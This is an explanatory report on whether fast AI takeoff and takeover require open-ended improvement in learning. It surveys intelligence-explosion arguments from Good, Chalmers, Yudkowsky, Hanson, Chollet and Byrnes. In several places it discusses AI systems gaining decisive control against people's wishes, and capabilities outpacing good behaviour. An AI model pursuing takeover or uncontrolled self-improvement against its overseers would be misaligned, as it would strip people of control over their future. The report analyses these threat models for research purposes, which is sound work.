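# Do fast AI takeoff and AI takeover require open-ended improvement in learning?

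## The question and its terms

AI takeoff is the passage from AI systems roughly as capable as people to systems far more capable than people. A fast takeoff takes a few years or less. Fast takeoff scenarios usually rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which help build still better ones. If each gain comes sooner than the last, the process becomes an intelligence explosion. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms and data drive the process while the stock of computer chips grows little. AI takeover is a separate event in which AI systems gain decisive control over people's future against people's wishes. It could come at the end of a fast takeoff, but the definition doesn't require one.

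The question is whether fast AI takeoff and AI takeover require AI that keeps getting better at learning, with no foreseeable limit. Something weaker might be enough: great skill at AI research alone, a learning method that reaches human efficiency and stops improving, or a very large number of copies of systems that learn no better than today's.

The answer determines whether a system that cannot learn as people do could still start a fast takeoff, or take over, and therefore what to watch for. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, call the speed-up of AI research by AI the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. That is the right indicator to watch if skill at research is enough for a general takeoff. If some further kind of learning is needed and missing,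 research could speed up a great deal without a general takeoff. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, argues something close to this in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026). He suspects that policymakers' growing attention to automated AI research is misplaced, because he expects most abilities to come from using AI in the economy.

### Training and use

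A current AI model is a neural network, a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights. A program feeds the network some examples, measures how far its output is from the wanted output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this with more examples. Large language models, which power today's chatbots and coding agents, get most of their knowledge from being trained this way to predict the next word of human writing. Developers then train them in reinforcement learning environments, which are constructed tasks with an automatic score, and this training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. After that, the developer normally freezes the weights, and people use the resulting model.

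A frozen model can still learn from its current input, such as a manual or its own notes, which researchers call in-context learning. But its weights don't change, so the next session starts from the same point unless somebody has saved the notes. Continual learning means retaining what one learns, as a person does in a new job. People in the field disagree about how much the lack of it in AI models matters. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers this lack a major bottleneck that will last more than a few years, and Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that the problem may be easier than it seems.

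### Skill and learning

Skill is how well a system performs a task now, however it acquired the ability. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice it needs to reach a given level of skill. An ageing chess master who no longer picks up new openings has much skill but little sample efficiency, while a gifted child with a first chess set has the reverse. Present AI systems resemble the master in being skilled but slow to learn. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to drive a car, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars.

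Training-compute efficiency is also different from sample efficiency, though the two are easy to confuse. If engineers find a way to process each training example with half the arithmetic, the same training run takes half as much computation, so training-compute efficiency doubles. Sample efficiency stays the same, because the network still needs just as many examples. When examples are scarce, a developer can also use more computation on each one to get more out of it.

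This matters because forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate from past gains in software efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of those gains might come from better data, and that much of the measured improvement might come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale. The research organisation Forethought thinks a software intelligence explosion would probably keep accelerating despite data shortages, but its *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) grants that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language model training has risen. Falling training costs are therefore weak evidence that machines have become better at learning.

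### What AlphaZero's training involved

AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, makes it unusually easy to distinguish skill from learning. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave a single algorithm the rules of a board game and almost nothing else. It started with random weights, so its first moves were random.

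The network takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each possible move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of how the game will end. Before each move, a search program plays forward from the position 800 times, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried much. It ends with its own probabilities over moves, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which tend to be better than the network's first guess because they rest on looking ahead. The program draws moves for both sides from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ until the game is over. The rules then give the result $z$, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

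$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z - v)^2$ penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The term with the logarithm pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search produced, and the term with the constant $c$ keeps the weights from growing too large. With the adjusted weights, the search chooses better moves, which gives the network better games to learn from.

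In chess, AlphaZero trained for nine hours and played 44 million games. After four hours it was already ahead of Stockfish, a world-champion chess program. In a later match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155 and lost six (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*).

The learning method did not improve during those nine hours. The formula, the network design and the search procedure stayed the same, and the size of the weight adjustments followed a simple schedule. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, always from random weights, so the 44 million games of chess did not reduce the 24 million games used to train the network for shogi, or Japanese chess. Training had produced a superhuman chess player that was no better at learning than before. So improvement at a task does not require improvement at learning, even when the gains are large and build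 on each other.

AlphaZero was not a good learner by human standards either. Someone who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 220,000 games, roughly 1/200 of AlphaZero's total.

Chess met most of the method's needs, so they are easy to overlook. The program had the complete rules, so it could simulate any position and always generate more practice games. The rules also determined every result unambiguously, so play that only looked good earned no reward. DeepMind supplied the computation, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. Learning takes longer where practice is slow or dangerous. Transformer points to a case study of self-driving cars by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The cars' development followed a path similar to AlphaZero's, but it has taken decades instead of hours because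 safety and practical constraints limit how quickly each round of learning can run.

AlphaZero's learning method generalised much better than the networks it trained. With almost no change of settings, it mastered chess, shogi and Go, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one approach can be both general and strong. Forethought emphasises that a network trained on chess is useless at Go, but the algorithm that trained it can learn Go from scratch. It infers that a learning algorithm developed by AI systems inside a data centre would probably work outside it too. The inference has some force, but all three games have exact rules and hide nothing from the players, so they are a narrow basis for a claim about workplaces such as law firms and factories.

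### Three things the phrase can mean

People who disagree about whether takeoff needs "open-ended improvement in learning" may have different things in mind.

The mildest is open-ended learning, in which the system keeps adding usable knowledge on its own, by the same method and with no evident ceiling. AlphaZero does not quite qualify, because chess has a best way to play, which experts believe leads to a draw. Human history is a better example. As Forethought notes, evolution shaped the human learning algorithm for hunting on the savannah, and people now use the same algorithm to learn string theory. (Writing and schools did change how people learn, so the example holds only if "method" refers to the brain alone.) Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness Is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable, which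 roughly means that it keeps surprising an observer who can still learn from it. They make the strong claim that any superhuman AI must be open-ended in this sense, but a system could meet their definition without ever changing how it learns.

A stronger possibility is that the learning method improves to human efficiency or somewhat past it, then levels off. This is much easier to believe than limitless gains, since people show that human-level sample efficiency is possible. Forethought expects AI to match or exceed it by the end of a software intelligence explosion.

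Open-ended improvement in learning means that each better learner finds a still better way to learn, with no limit in view. From here on, this report uses the phrase only in this sense. I. J. Good's 1965 argument about machines that design ever better machines easily suggests this kind of improvement, but there is no example of it among people or existing machines.

A formula from Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improving AI, helps to keep the cases apart:

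$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)})$$

Here $X$ is the thing being improved, $\Phi$ is the feedback on how well it does, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the improver, the mechanism that turns feedback into changes. Training updated AlphaZero's weights 700,000 times, always by the same rule. Liu and colleagues reserve "recursive self-improvement" for cases where the improver changes as well. This report also applies the term to AI systems that build better AI by an unchanging method.

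Experiments show a gap between making a better system and making a better improver. In Liu and colleagues' AIDE² system, a fixed improver rewrote an AI research agent into a stronger one. When that stronger agent took over the improver's job, from the same starting point as the original improver, the two finished with task scores of about 0.780 and 0.782, though three runs each are too few to support a firm conclusion. In another system, MetaRSI-v1, the second round of changes added 7.2 points with an updated improver and 4.9 without the update, but over five rounds the gains shrank in both cases. An improver can evidently improve, but these results fall far short of improvement without limit.

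### Where a scenario might need better learning

A takeoff or takeover scenario could require better learning at four points, and the answer may differ at each.

AI systems must be good enough at AI research to start the feedback loop. Forethought sets the threshold at the point where a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone, and expects that those systems would still need far more data than a person to learn a new skill. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, presses the opposing worry that research means forming new concepts, and that a model with frozen weights cannot build on concepts it has only just met. One commenter replies that models already know so much from training, and AI research still has so many easy gains left,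 that automating the research may take little new learning of this kind.

To accelerate, the loop must also add enough research power in each round to outpace the growing difficulty of the next, since the easy discoveries are made first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the empirical evidence suggests automated research could do this. Learning might become the weak point later, once AI systems have invented techniques that they can't learn about from human writing.

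The problem of data is most severe when AI ability has to spread beyond AI research, because an AI company has few records of how people do most jobs. Greater sample efficiency would let a system learn more from those records. But Reed objects that for most tasks the relevant data does not exist, and no degree of efficiency helps a system learn without data.

An AI takeover requires whatever abilities would let AI systems gain control and keep it. These abilities might be few, and the systems might already have them from training. Or the systems might have to learn quickly during a conflict, against people who keep changing their tactics.

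The main views differ on these four points. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Byrnes expects the danger to come from a different, brain-like kind of AI with an open-ended ability to create knowledge. Byrnes thinks language models will never match that ability. Forethought expects automated AI research to come first, with systems that are still poor learners, and to produce better learning, among other things. Reed holds that most abilities come only from practice in the world, so automating AI research would not quickly yield AI that is superhuman in every area. A fourth view, which concerns only takeover, is that enough copies of sufficiently skilled systems could seize control even if AI never became better at learning than it is now.

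## What the original argument for an intelligence explosion assumes

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion is about designing machines, and learning plays no part in it. It comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The argument then runs as follows:

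1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines are better designers in turn, and so on, until they leave human intelligence far behind.

The definition covers learning, which is presumably an intellectual activity, but the argument doesn't use that part of it. A machine that was very bad at learning French or learning to drive would be enough, as long as it designed machines better than people do. Good had required even less in 1959. In the passage that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, the machine only has to be "good enough" for people to set it to work designing a better one.

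Unlike Good, Turing had started from learning. According to Hall (2007) in *Self-improving AI*, Turing estimated in 1950 that about sixty programmers might need fifty years to write an intelligent program by hand, and proposed programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it. Good's machine could have acquired its skill through such teaching or in any other way.

Good's reasoning holds for one step. Suppose people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design a machine better than any that people could design, and so better than itself, since people designed it. If its successor is a better designer again, the same reasoning applies to the next machine. But the argument puts no lower limit on the size of each improvement. If the first machine improves on its designers by 10%, the next improves on the first by 5%, the one after that by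 2.5% and so on, the improvements never stop, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument so that sceptics would have to say which part they reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one that surpasses the most intelligent person by as much as that person surpasses a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. Each premise holds "absent defeaters", and these defeaters include disasters, resource shortages and decisions not to build the next system.

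Chalmers allows centuries for the arrival of AI and decades for each later step. His conclusion could therefore be true without a fast takeoff as this report defines it, although he thinks it reasonable to expect the last step within years.

The step from AI to AI+ depends on an extendible method, meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at reproducing does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer has the same weakness, because a more faithful copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because Chalmers expects that soon after it produced AI, people could improve the learning algorithm and extend the training.

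At this step of the argument, better learning is one way to get just past human level, but learning does not have to keep improving after that. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered that for this step "small finite extendibility is enough".

The intelligence explosion is the step from AI+ to AI++. If AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its designer, and $\delta$ is the gap in intelligence between them, then each system AIₙ has to design a successor that is more intelligent than itself by at least $\delta$. This requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis rules out gains in intelligence that shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, and Chalmers regards it as the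 argument's most crucial assumption.

It is also the only premise that requires improvement to continue, but Chalmers points out that it can be limited to some number of generations $k$, perhaps 100, so long as $k$ steps are enough to reach superintelligence. If each system is 10% more intelligent than its designer, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, then 49 generations are enough, even if improvement stops after that.

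The ability to design is what has to improve over those generations. Chalmers doubts that any single method would work all the way from AI to AI++, and expects more intelligent systems to keep inventing new ones. If the new methods are learning algorithms, learning would improve a good deal, but by a finite amount.

Whether a system is "10% better" also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one. The argument is interesting only if the measure fits what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

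Many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing at all, so Chalmers gives a second version that does without it. Let $G$ be some capacity, such as programming ability, and let $G'(x)$ be the highest level of $G$ that a system $x$ can give to a system it creates. $G$ is self-amplifying if people can create systems with more of it than they have themselves, and if, for any later systems $a$ and $b$ where $a$ has more of it than $b$,

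$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \geq \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

So if one system has 10% more programming ability than another, the best programmer it can create is at least 10% better than the best one the other can create. Suppose people build a system with $\delta$ times their own programming ability, where $\delta$ is now a ratio greater than 1. That system can build one with at least $\delta$ times its own ability, and after $n$ generations programming ability is at least $\delta^n$ times the human level.

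On its own, this gives an explosion only in programming ability. A separate premise has to connect $G$ with whatever other capacity $H$ people care about. Chalmers's examples include doing science, creating weapons and taking over the world. The connection can be loose, as long as every level of $H$ comes with some sufficiently high level of $G$. Or $G$ might go along with the capacity to *create* systems that have $H$. For instance, skill at design may not make a system happy, but it might enable the system to design happy ones.

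This looser connection could let skill at AI research alone produce general ability. An AI researcher that knew no law could still build a system that learns law. But that system would need data to learn from, and the formula has no term for data. Reed's objection about missing data applies here.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument. He replies that small differences between designers seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is that Turing helped to give the world the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is weak support, because Turing drew heavily on other people's mathematics, and comparing two people cannot show that a ratio holds over dozens of generations.

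The 2012 reply also contains a parody that counts against the thesis. A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested that a "superteacher" could train better teachers than any existing teacher can, and that those teachers could train better ones still, producing a teaching explosion. In this case the ability that improves really is passing on knowledge, and the conclusion is hard to believe. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the capacity of the brain probably sets a limit. A defender of Good can answer that an AI designer can change the brain as well as teach it. That is a fair answer about the limit, but it gives no reason to think that improvements stay proportionate from one generation to the next.

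### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) treated the proportionality thesis as a question about investment. He asked what a system gains by using its thinking to improve its own thinking, and called this gain the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". The system could invest in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. A better way of learning would be one kind of better algorithm, so it is one of several possible investments.

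Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in December 1942, to illustrate why the size of the return matters, though he says he is not arguing by analogy. Each neutron in a reactor gives rise to an average of $k$ new neutrons. The reaction dies away if $k$ is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. In Fermi's reactor, $k$ was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. If $k$ had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

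AI self-improvement might go in any of three ways. If a system's improvement is only the logarithm of the work it puts in, self-improvement fizzles. With base-10 logarithms, a million units of work would bring 6 units of improvement, and adding those 6 units to the work would raise the improvement to only about 6.000003. If returns were slightly above break-even, growth would resemble that of the world economy, with AI gradually raising the rate. An explosion needs returns well above break-even and short delays, so the system would have to improve by rewriting its software or acquiring more existing hardware, without waiting for new chip factories.

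Yudkowsky expects high returns mainly because people have never been able to reinvest in their own brains. Farming, science and computers brought large gains, but nobody could use those gains to grow a larger brain, speed up its neurons or improve its basic algorithms. AI systems could do all of these. This difference suggests that economic history is a poor guide, but it shows only that AI would have more things to invest in than people have had. It is little help in estimating how much each investment would return, which Yudkowsky presents as an open problem. Later researchers have built numerical growth models to address it, and the philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that the growth would last.

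### Speed and the limits of learning

Faster hardware is the clearest example of a large gain without any improvement in learning. Hall, a computer scientist, imagines a human-level AI that cannot improve itself. If computers kept getting cheaper at the then-current rate, ten years later the same software would run 1,000 times as fast as a person at the same cost. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. But its method of learning would be unchanged, so it would learn things sooner without being able to learn anything it could never have learned at its original speed.

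Hall therefore treats the limits of learning as a separate question. He calls a learner "universal" if it can improve itself without limit. A mind that can build its equal isn't necessarily universal, because it may be unable to exceed its own level.

There are good reasons to doubt that universal learners exist. Chimpanzees learn, but they would never build a chimp-level AI however long they worked at it, so making them faster would not help. Two programs by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, AM and Eurisko, came closest to the self-improvement that early AI researchers wanted, but both stopped making progress. Also, a learner becomes quick by assuming a lot in advance about what it will find, but the more it assumes, the less it can learn.

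Hall finds science the most persuasive example on the other side. Individual scientists have limited memories, get set in their ways and die, but the scientific community shows no upper limit on what it can learn. A machine with human-level intelligence could emulate such a community, so Hall concludes that human-level learning is enough after all. In this report's terms, science is a case of open-ended learning, as is human history as a whole.

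Hall infers that a takeoff needs a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists, and so would come more slowly than many had imagined. Part of this reasoning is outdated, because Hall expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, and programming is now among the things AI systems do best. The need for a community would also slow a takeoff less than it appears, because the owner of one suitable system can copy it.

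### General insights or accumulated content

If a community of researchers is necessary, what it contributes matters. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries.

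Hanson suggested that the nearest real-life equivalent to UberTool was the team led by computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962, Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. A few years later, Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Their tools had not made them radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have changed this, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights" that build up across a large community of makers and users.

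Yudkowsky attributed the difference largely to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes its own structure. Engelbart's tools helped people write and share documents, but people still did the thinking, with the same brains as before. Yudkowsky thought the rise of human brains was a better precedent for AI than Engelbart's laboratory.

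Applied to AI, this is a disagreement about what ability consists of. If ability rests mostly on a few general insights into how to think and learn, a system that has them can work out the rest for itself, and one laboratory could pull far ahead. If it rests mostly on a large stock of specific knowledge, a better learner would acquire that knowledge faster but would still have to get it from many places, and some of it would come only as fast as people and machines produced it. Neither position depends on learning improving without limit, since a few insights, found once, would be enough even for Yudkowsky's.

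Evidence from later AI systems is mixed. AlphaZero mastered three games with one algorithm, which fits the view that emphasizes general insights, but language models' dependence on human writing fits Hanson's view better.

### Intelligence and its situation

François Chollet, the creator of the AI programming library Keras, took the case for accumulated content further in a 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He argued that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and a set of problems, so human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus. A smart child raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and most of what people call their intelligence lies outside their heads, in books, tools and institutions. Chollet concluded that improving a brain in isolation would soon stop helping.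 He added that people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world.

Yudkowsky's answer, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), goes through the essay passage by passage. To the claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence, he replies that learners can be more or less general, and gives an example with coins. A program that always puts the chance of heads at 73% is perfect for a coin with that bias and useless for any other. Laplace's rule of succession is more general. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it puts the chance that the next flip is heads at

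$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

Before any flips, Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads as one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. Within a couple of hundred flips, the rule does nearly as well on the 73% coin as the program built for it, and it can also learn the bias of a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A person is more general still, and would notice a repeating pattern of one head and two tails, where Laplace's rule would only estimate that tails is more likely.

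The example shows that a more general learner needs some extra experience. Yudkowsky accepts that a learner always needs some, but denies that it must need a lot. His evidence is that AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, surpassed the accumulated human knowledge of Go in three days of playing itself. This is good evidence against the view that culture is irreplaceable in principle. It is a weaker basis for forecasts about science or business, which lack the advantages of a board game. How much experience a learner needs in those fields is the question in dispute.

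Yudkowsky's argument about exceptional people is stronger. All human brains have much the same design, so we can infer little from the differences between people about what a very different design could do, just as we couldn't tell whether people can reach the Moon by studying the cleverest chimpanzee. He also doubts that a civilisation combines its members' thinking efficiently, and cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online.

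Chollet's other argument is that self-improving systems are already common and do not explode. Science produces tools and knowledge that help scientists do more science, yet in his 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet saw roughly linear progress in every field he knew. The 2017 essay adds that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. In a later interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but expects that improving one part of a system will make another part the bottleneck.

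Yudkowsky replies that the world economy also has many bottlenecks, and it has grown exponentially because people find ways around them. He guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress only 50 times faster, since they would still have to wait for experiments. Progress would still accelerate enormously despite this severe bottleneck. He largely agrees with Chollet about the facts of recent science, and blames bureaucracy.

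Hall uses the same example, science, but sees an exponential trend. The disagreement may be partly about units. A quantity that doubles every decade rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and there is no agreed unit for scientific progress. Chollet's comparison also raises a separate problem for Good's argument. The world had far more physicists after 1950 than before, so if they achieved only about as much, each unit of research effort produced less. A loop that ran on research effort would have to overcome that decline.

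### Two meanings of intelligence

The trouble with units affects the word "intelligence" as well. Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, finds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* moves between different senses of it. Sometimes it means being able to do all or most of the mental tasks that people can do. Sometimes it means a single measurable quantity, like an IQ score. (A further sense, skill at prediction and planning, matters more to Fodor's criticism of what Bostrom says about AI systems' goals.)

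The argument for an explosion seems to need both senses of intelligence. The claim that a superintelligent system would be better than people at designing AI uses the broad sense, because such a system would be better at every mental task, including designing AI. The claim that its intelligence would then grow at a rate that depends on its current level needs a single quantity that can grow. Fodor objects that if intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, there may be no such quantity, and each ability may need its own improvements, in the right balance with the others.

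One commenter replies that the argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. If an AI is better than people at every mental task, it is also better at improving any given ability, and at getting better at improving it. So it can build a system better than itself. Another commenter adds that an AI could improve several abilities at once. Fodor answers that skill at improving an ability may have little to do with having the ability, since someone can design a strong chess program without being a strong chess player.

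The commenter is right that a next step would be available. But this repeats Good's one-step argument with a list of abilities in place of intelligence, and it still does not determine whether the steps shrink. Fodor's chess example is a weaker objection to Chalmers's second version, which does not assume that all abilities grow together. That version requires only that improvements in the ability to design AI lead to further improvements in that ability. Whether ability in chess, law or salesmanship also grows is a separate question about $H$.

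### What the argument leaves open

The classical argument assumes that machines can design AI better than people do, that the gains stay large enough for perhaps dozens of generations, and that skill at design can lead to other abilities. None of these assumptions requires any of the machines to learn as efficiently as a person. The argument doesn't specify how each designer finds the next improvement. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess what principles its successors would devise.

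A designer might find enough improvements using what it knew when its training ended. Or it might need to run experiments and keep notes on them, or to master ideas that no one had thought of when it was trained. In the last case, learning would be necessary in practice, although it is not among the argument's premises. Byrnes's later view starts from this case. The argument also leaves out how long each generation takes and how much data and computation it uses, so it cannot establish whether a takeoff would be fast.

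Good's argument does not establish a takeover either. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*). He did not explain what would make a machine docile, or what abilities a machine that was not docile would need to take control.

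## The view that takeoff begins with open-ended learning

Steven Byrnes expects AI to far surpass people once somebody builds a system that can keep working things out for itself. He calls this ability autonomous learning, and he thinks that language models do not have it to any significant degree. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with paper and pens. They come out with more and better knowledge of mathematics, although nobody has given them any new information, and they would learn still more in another month. AlphaZero also improved for as long as it played against itself.

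### What the mathematicians can do

Byrnes divides this kind of progress into three ingredients. The mathematicians generate and share ideas, select the ones that hold up, and accumulate results without any evident limit, because they can build on each idea they keep. Natural selection has the same ingredients: mutation, survival and inheritance.

A small calculation shows why selection matters so much. Suppose a language model answers a hard question correctly 30% of the time. If its developers collect 1,000 of its answers and train it on all of them, it learns to be right 30% of the time, which it already was. More generally, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model produces the output $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability it would give to $x$ after further training. Training the model on its own outputs pushes this quantity down:

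$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)$$

The quantity is smallest when $q$ equals $p$, so at best this training leaves the model unchanged. A commenter made this point in a discussion of one of Byrnes's interviews. Training on only the 300 or so correct answers would improve the model, but someone or something would have to pick them out.

In chess, the rules determine which attempts succeed. In mathematics, a developer can use Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and train a model on the proofs that pass. But people developed mathematics for thousands of years without Lean. Byrnes credits this to discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else one knows. Discernment works in any field, including law, military strategy and running a business, where no program can check the answers. It also improves with use, so people who think about mathematics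 for years become better judges of which mathematical ideas are worth pursuing.

So Byrnes's learners improve at learning in one respect, because better judgement helps them learn more from the next problem. But they acquire that judgement by a learning method that stays the same, just as a mathematician's brain works in much the same way at fifty as at twenty-five.

Byrnes considers a cynical objection, that the fields without an outside check are the ones that have made no progress in fifty years. On this view, armies change their strategies only after losing battles, and bad companies disappear only by going bankrupt. He finds some truth in this but thinks it is far too strong. Most intellectual work combines new evidence with discernment. He compares evidence to fuel and discernment to "the engine and steering wheel", because people need discernment to decide which experiments to run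 and what the results mean. He adds that in every science some researchers make much more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. This is good evidence that judgement matters, but it doesn't settle how much progress good judgement could produce if new measurements were scarce.

Byrnes accepts that language models have some discernment. A model will often correct an explanation halfway through a problem because it doesn't fit the facts, but if its weights are frozen, it keeps the correction only while that correction remains in the current input. A person who realises that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and a scientific community can leave the mistake out of the next textbook, so that the next generation doesn't learn it. AI systems' proofs of famous conjectures in 2026 show that models can go well beyond the published record on a particular problem, but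 they are weaker evidence that a model could build a new field over many years.

### Growth without a better brain

One reader of the essay replied that AI abilities should grow gradually, because each improvement takes much more computing power. Byrnes answered that he had a different kind of growth in mind. Over the past 100,000 years, humans went from making stone tools to making nuclear weapons with basically the same brains, and without anyone giving them new training data or a better learning algorithm. Language models, by contrast, improve over six months because engineers give them more layers, more data or a new training procedure.

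Byrnes therefore distinguishes autonomous learning from scaling, in which developers make models larger and train them for longer. He also distinguishes it from automated AI research as people usually picture it, in which AI systems design the next model in place of engineers. The human equivalent of such research would be people redesigning their own brains, and humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without doing that.

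Byrnes thinks a takeoff needs open-ended learning, and that somebody has to invent a method that provides it, but that the method doesn't have to keep improving afterwards. This is the most important part of his case for the question of whether takeoff requires better and better learning.

Human history gives much less support for a fast takeoff, since it unfolded over 100,000 years. Byrnes bases his argument for speed on computers, much as Hall did. He said in a 2026 interview that if human-level AI is possible, then so is human-level AI that thinks 100 times as fast, and so are a million copies in constant communication.

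Byrnes calls the arrival of open-ended autonomous learning a "sharp left turn". Nate Soares of MIRI had used the phrase in 2022 for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. Byrnes thinks the turn might happen in a single training run, if a better algorithm let the system's abilities keep climbing, but he would bet on a slower transition, perhaps one of a couple of years.

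Byrnes therefore disagrees with people who expect AI to automate research first. Many of them hope that AI systems will soon do most of the work of making later systems safe. Byrnes can imagine today's kind of model raising a safety researcher's productivity by about 50%. He thinks that a tenfold increase, or replacing the researcher, would take an AI that already has all three ingredients and is therefore dangerous.

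### Is human evolution evidence for a jump?

Pope (2023), a well-known critic of the argument from human history, grants in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that human abilities rose sharply once culture appeared, but attributes the rise to a cause that is absent from AI development.

In most animal species, each generation learns a great deal, but nearly all of it is lost when that generation dies. Only the genes carry over, and they change very slowly. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Pope estimates that if a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, a person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. By this estimate, even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

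On this account, the jump was sudden because almost all of what brains learned had previously been lost. AI developers waste far less, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of small learners and deleting each one. Pope writes that to reproduce the human jump, a developer would have to build one learning process inside another, give the inner one billions of times more optimisation power, and let it run unsupervised. Researchers have tried milder versions of this, including a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation on its inner loop as on its outer one. Later work reached about the same performance with almost none of the inner computation.

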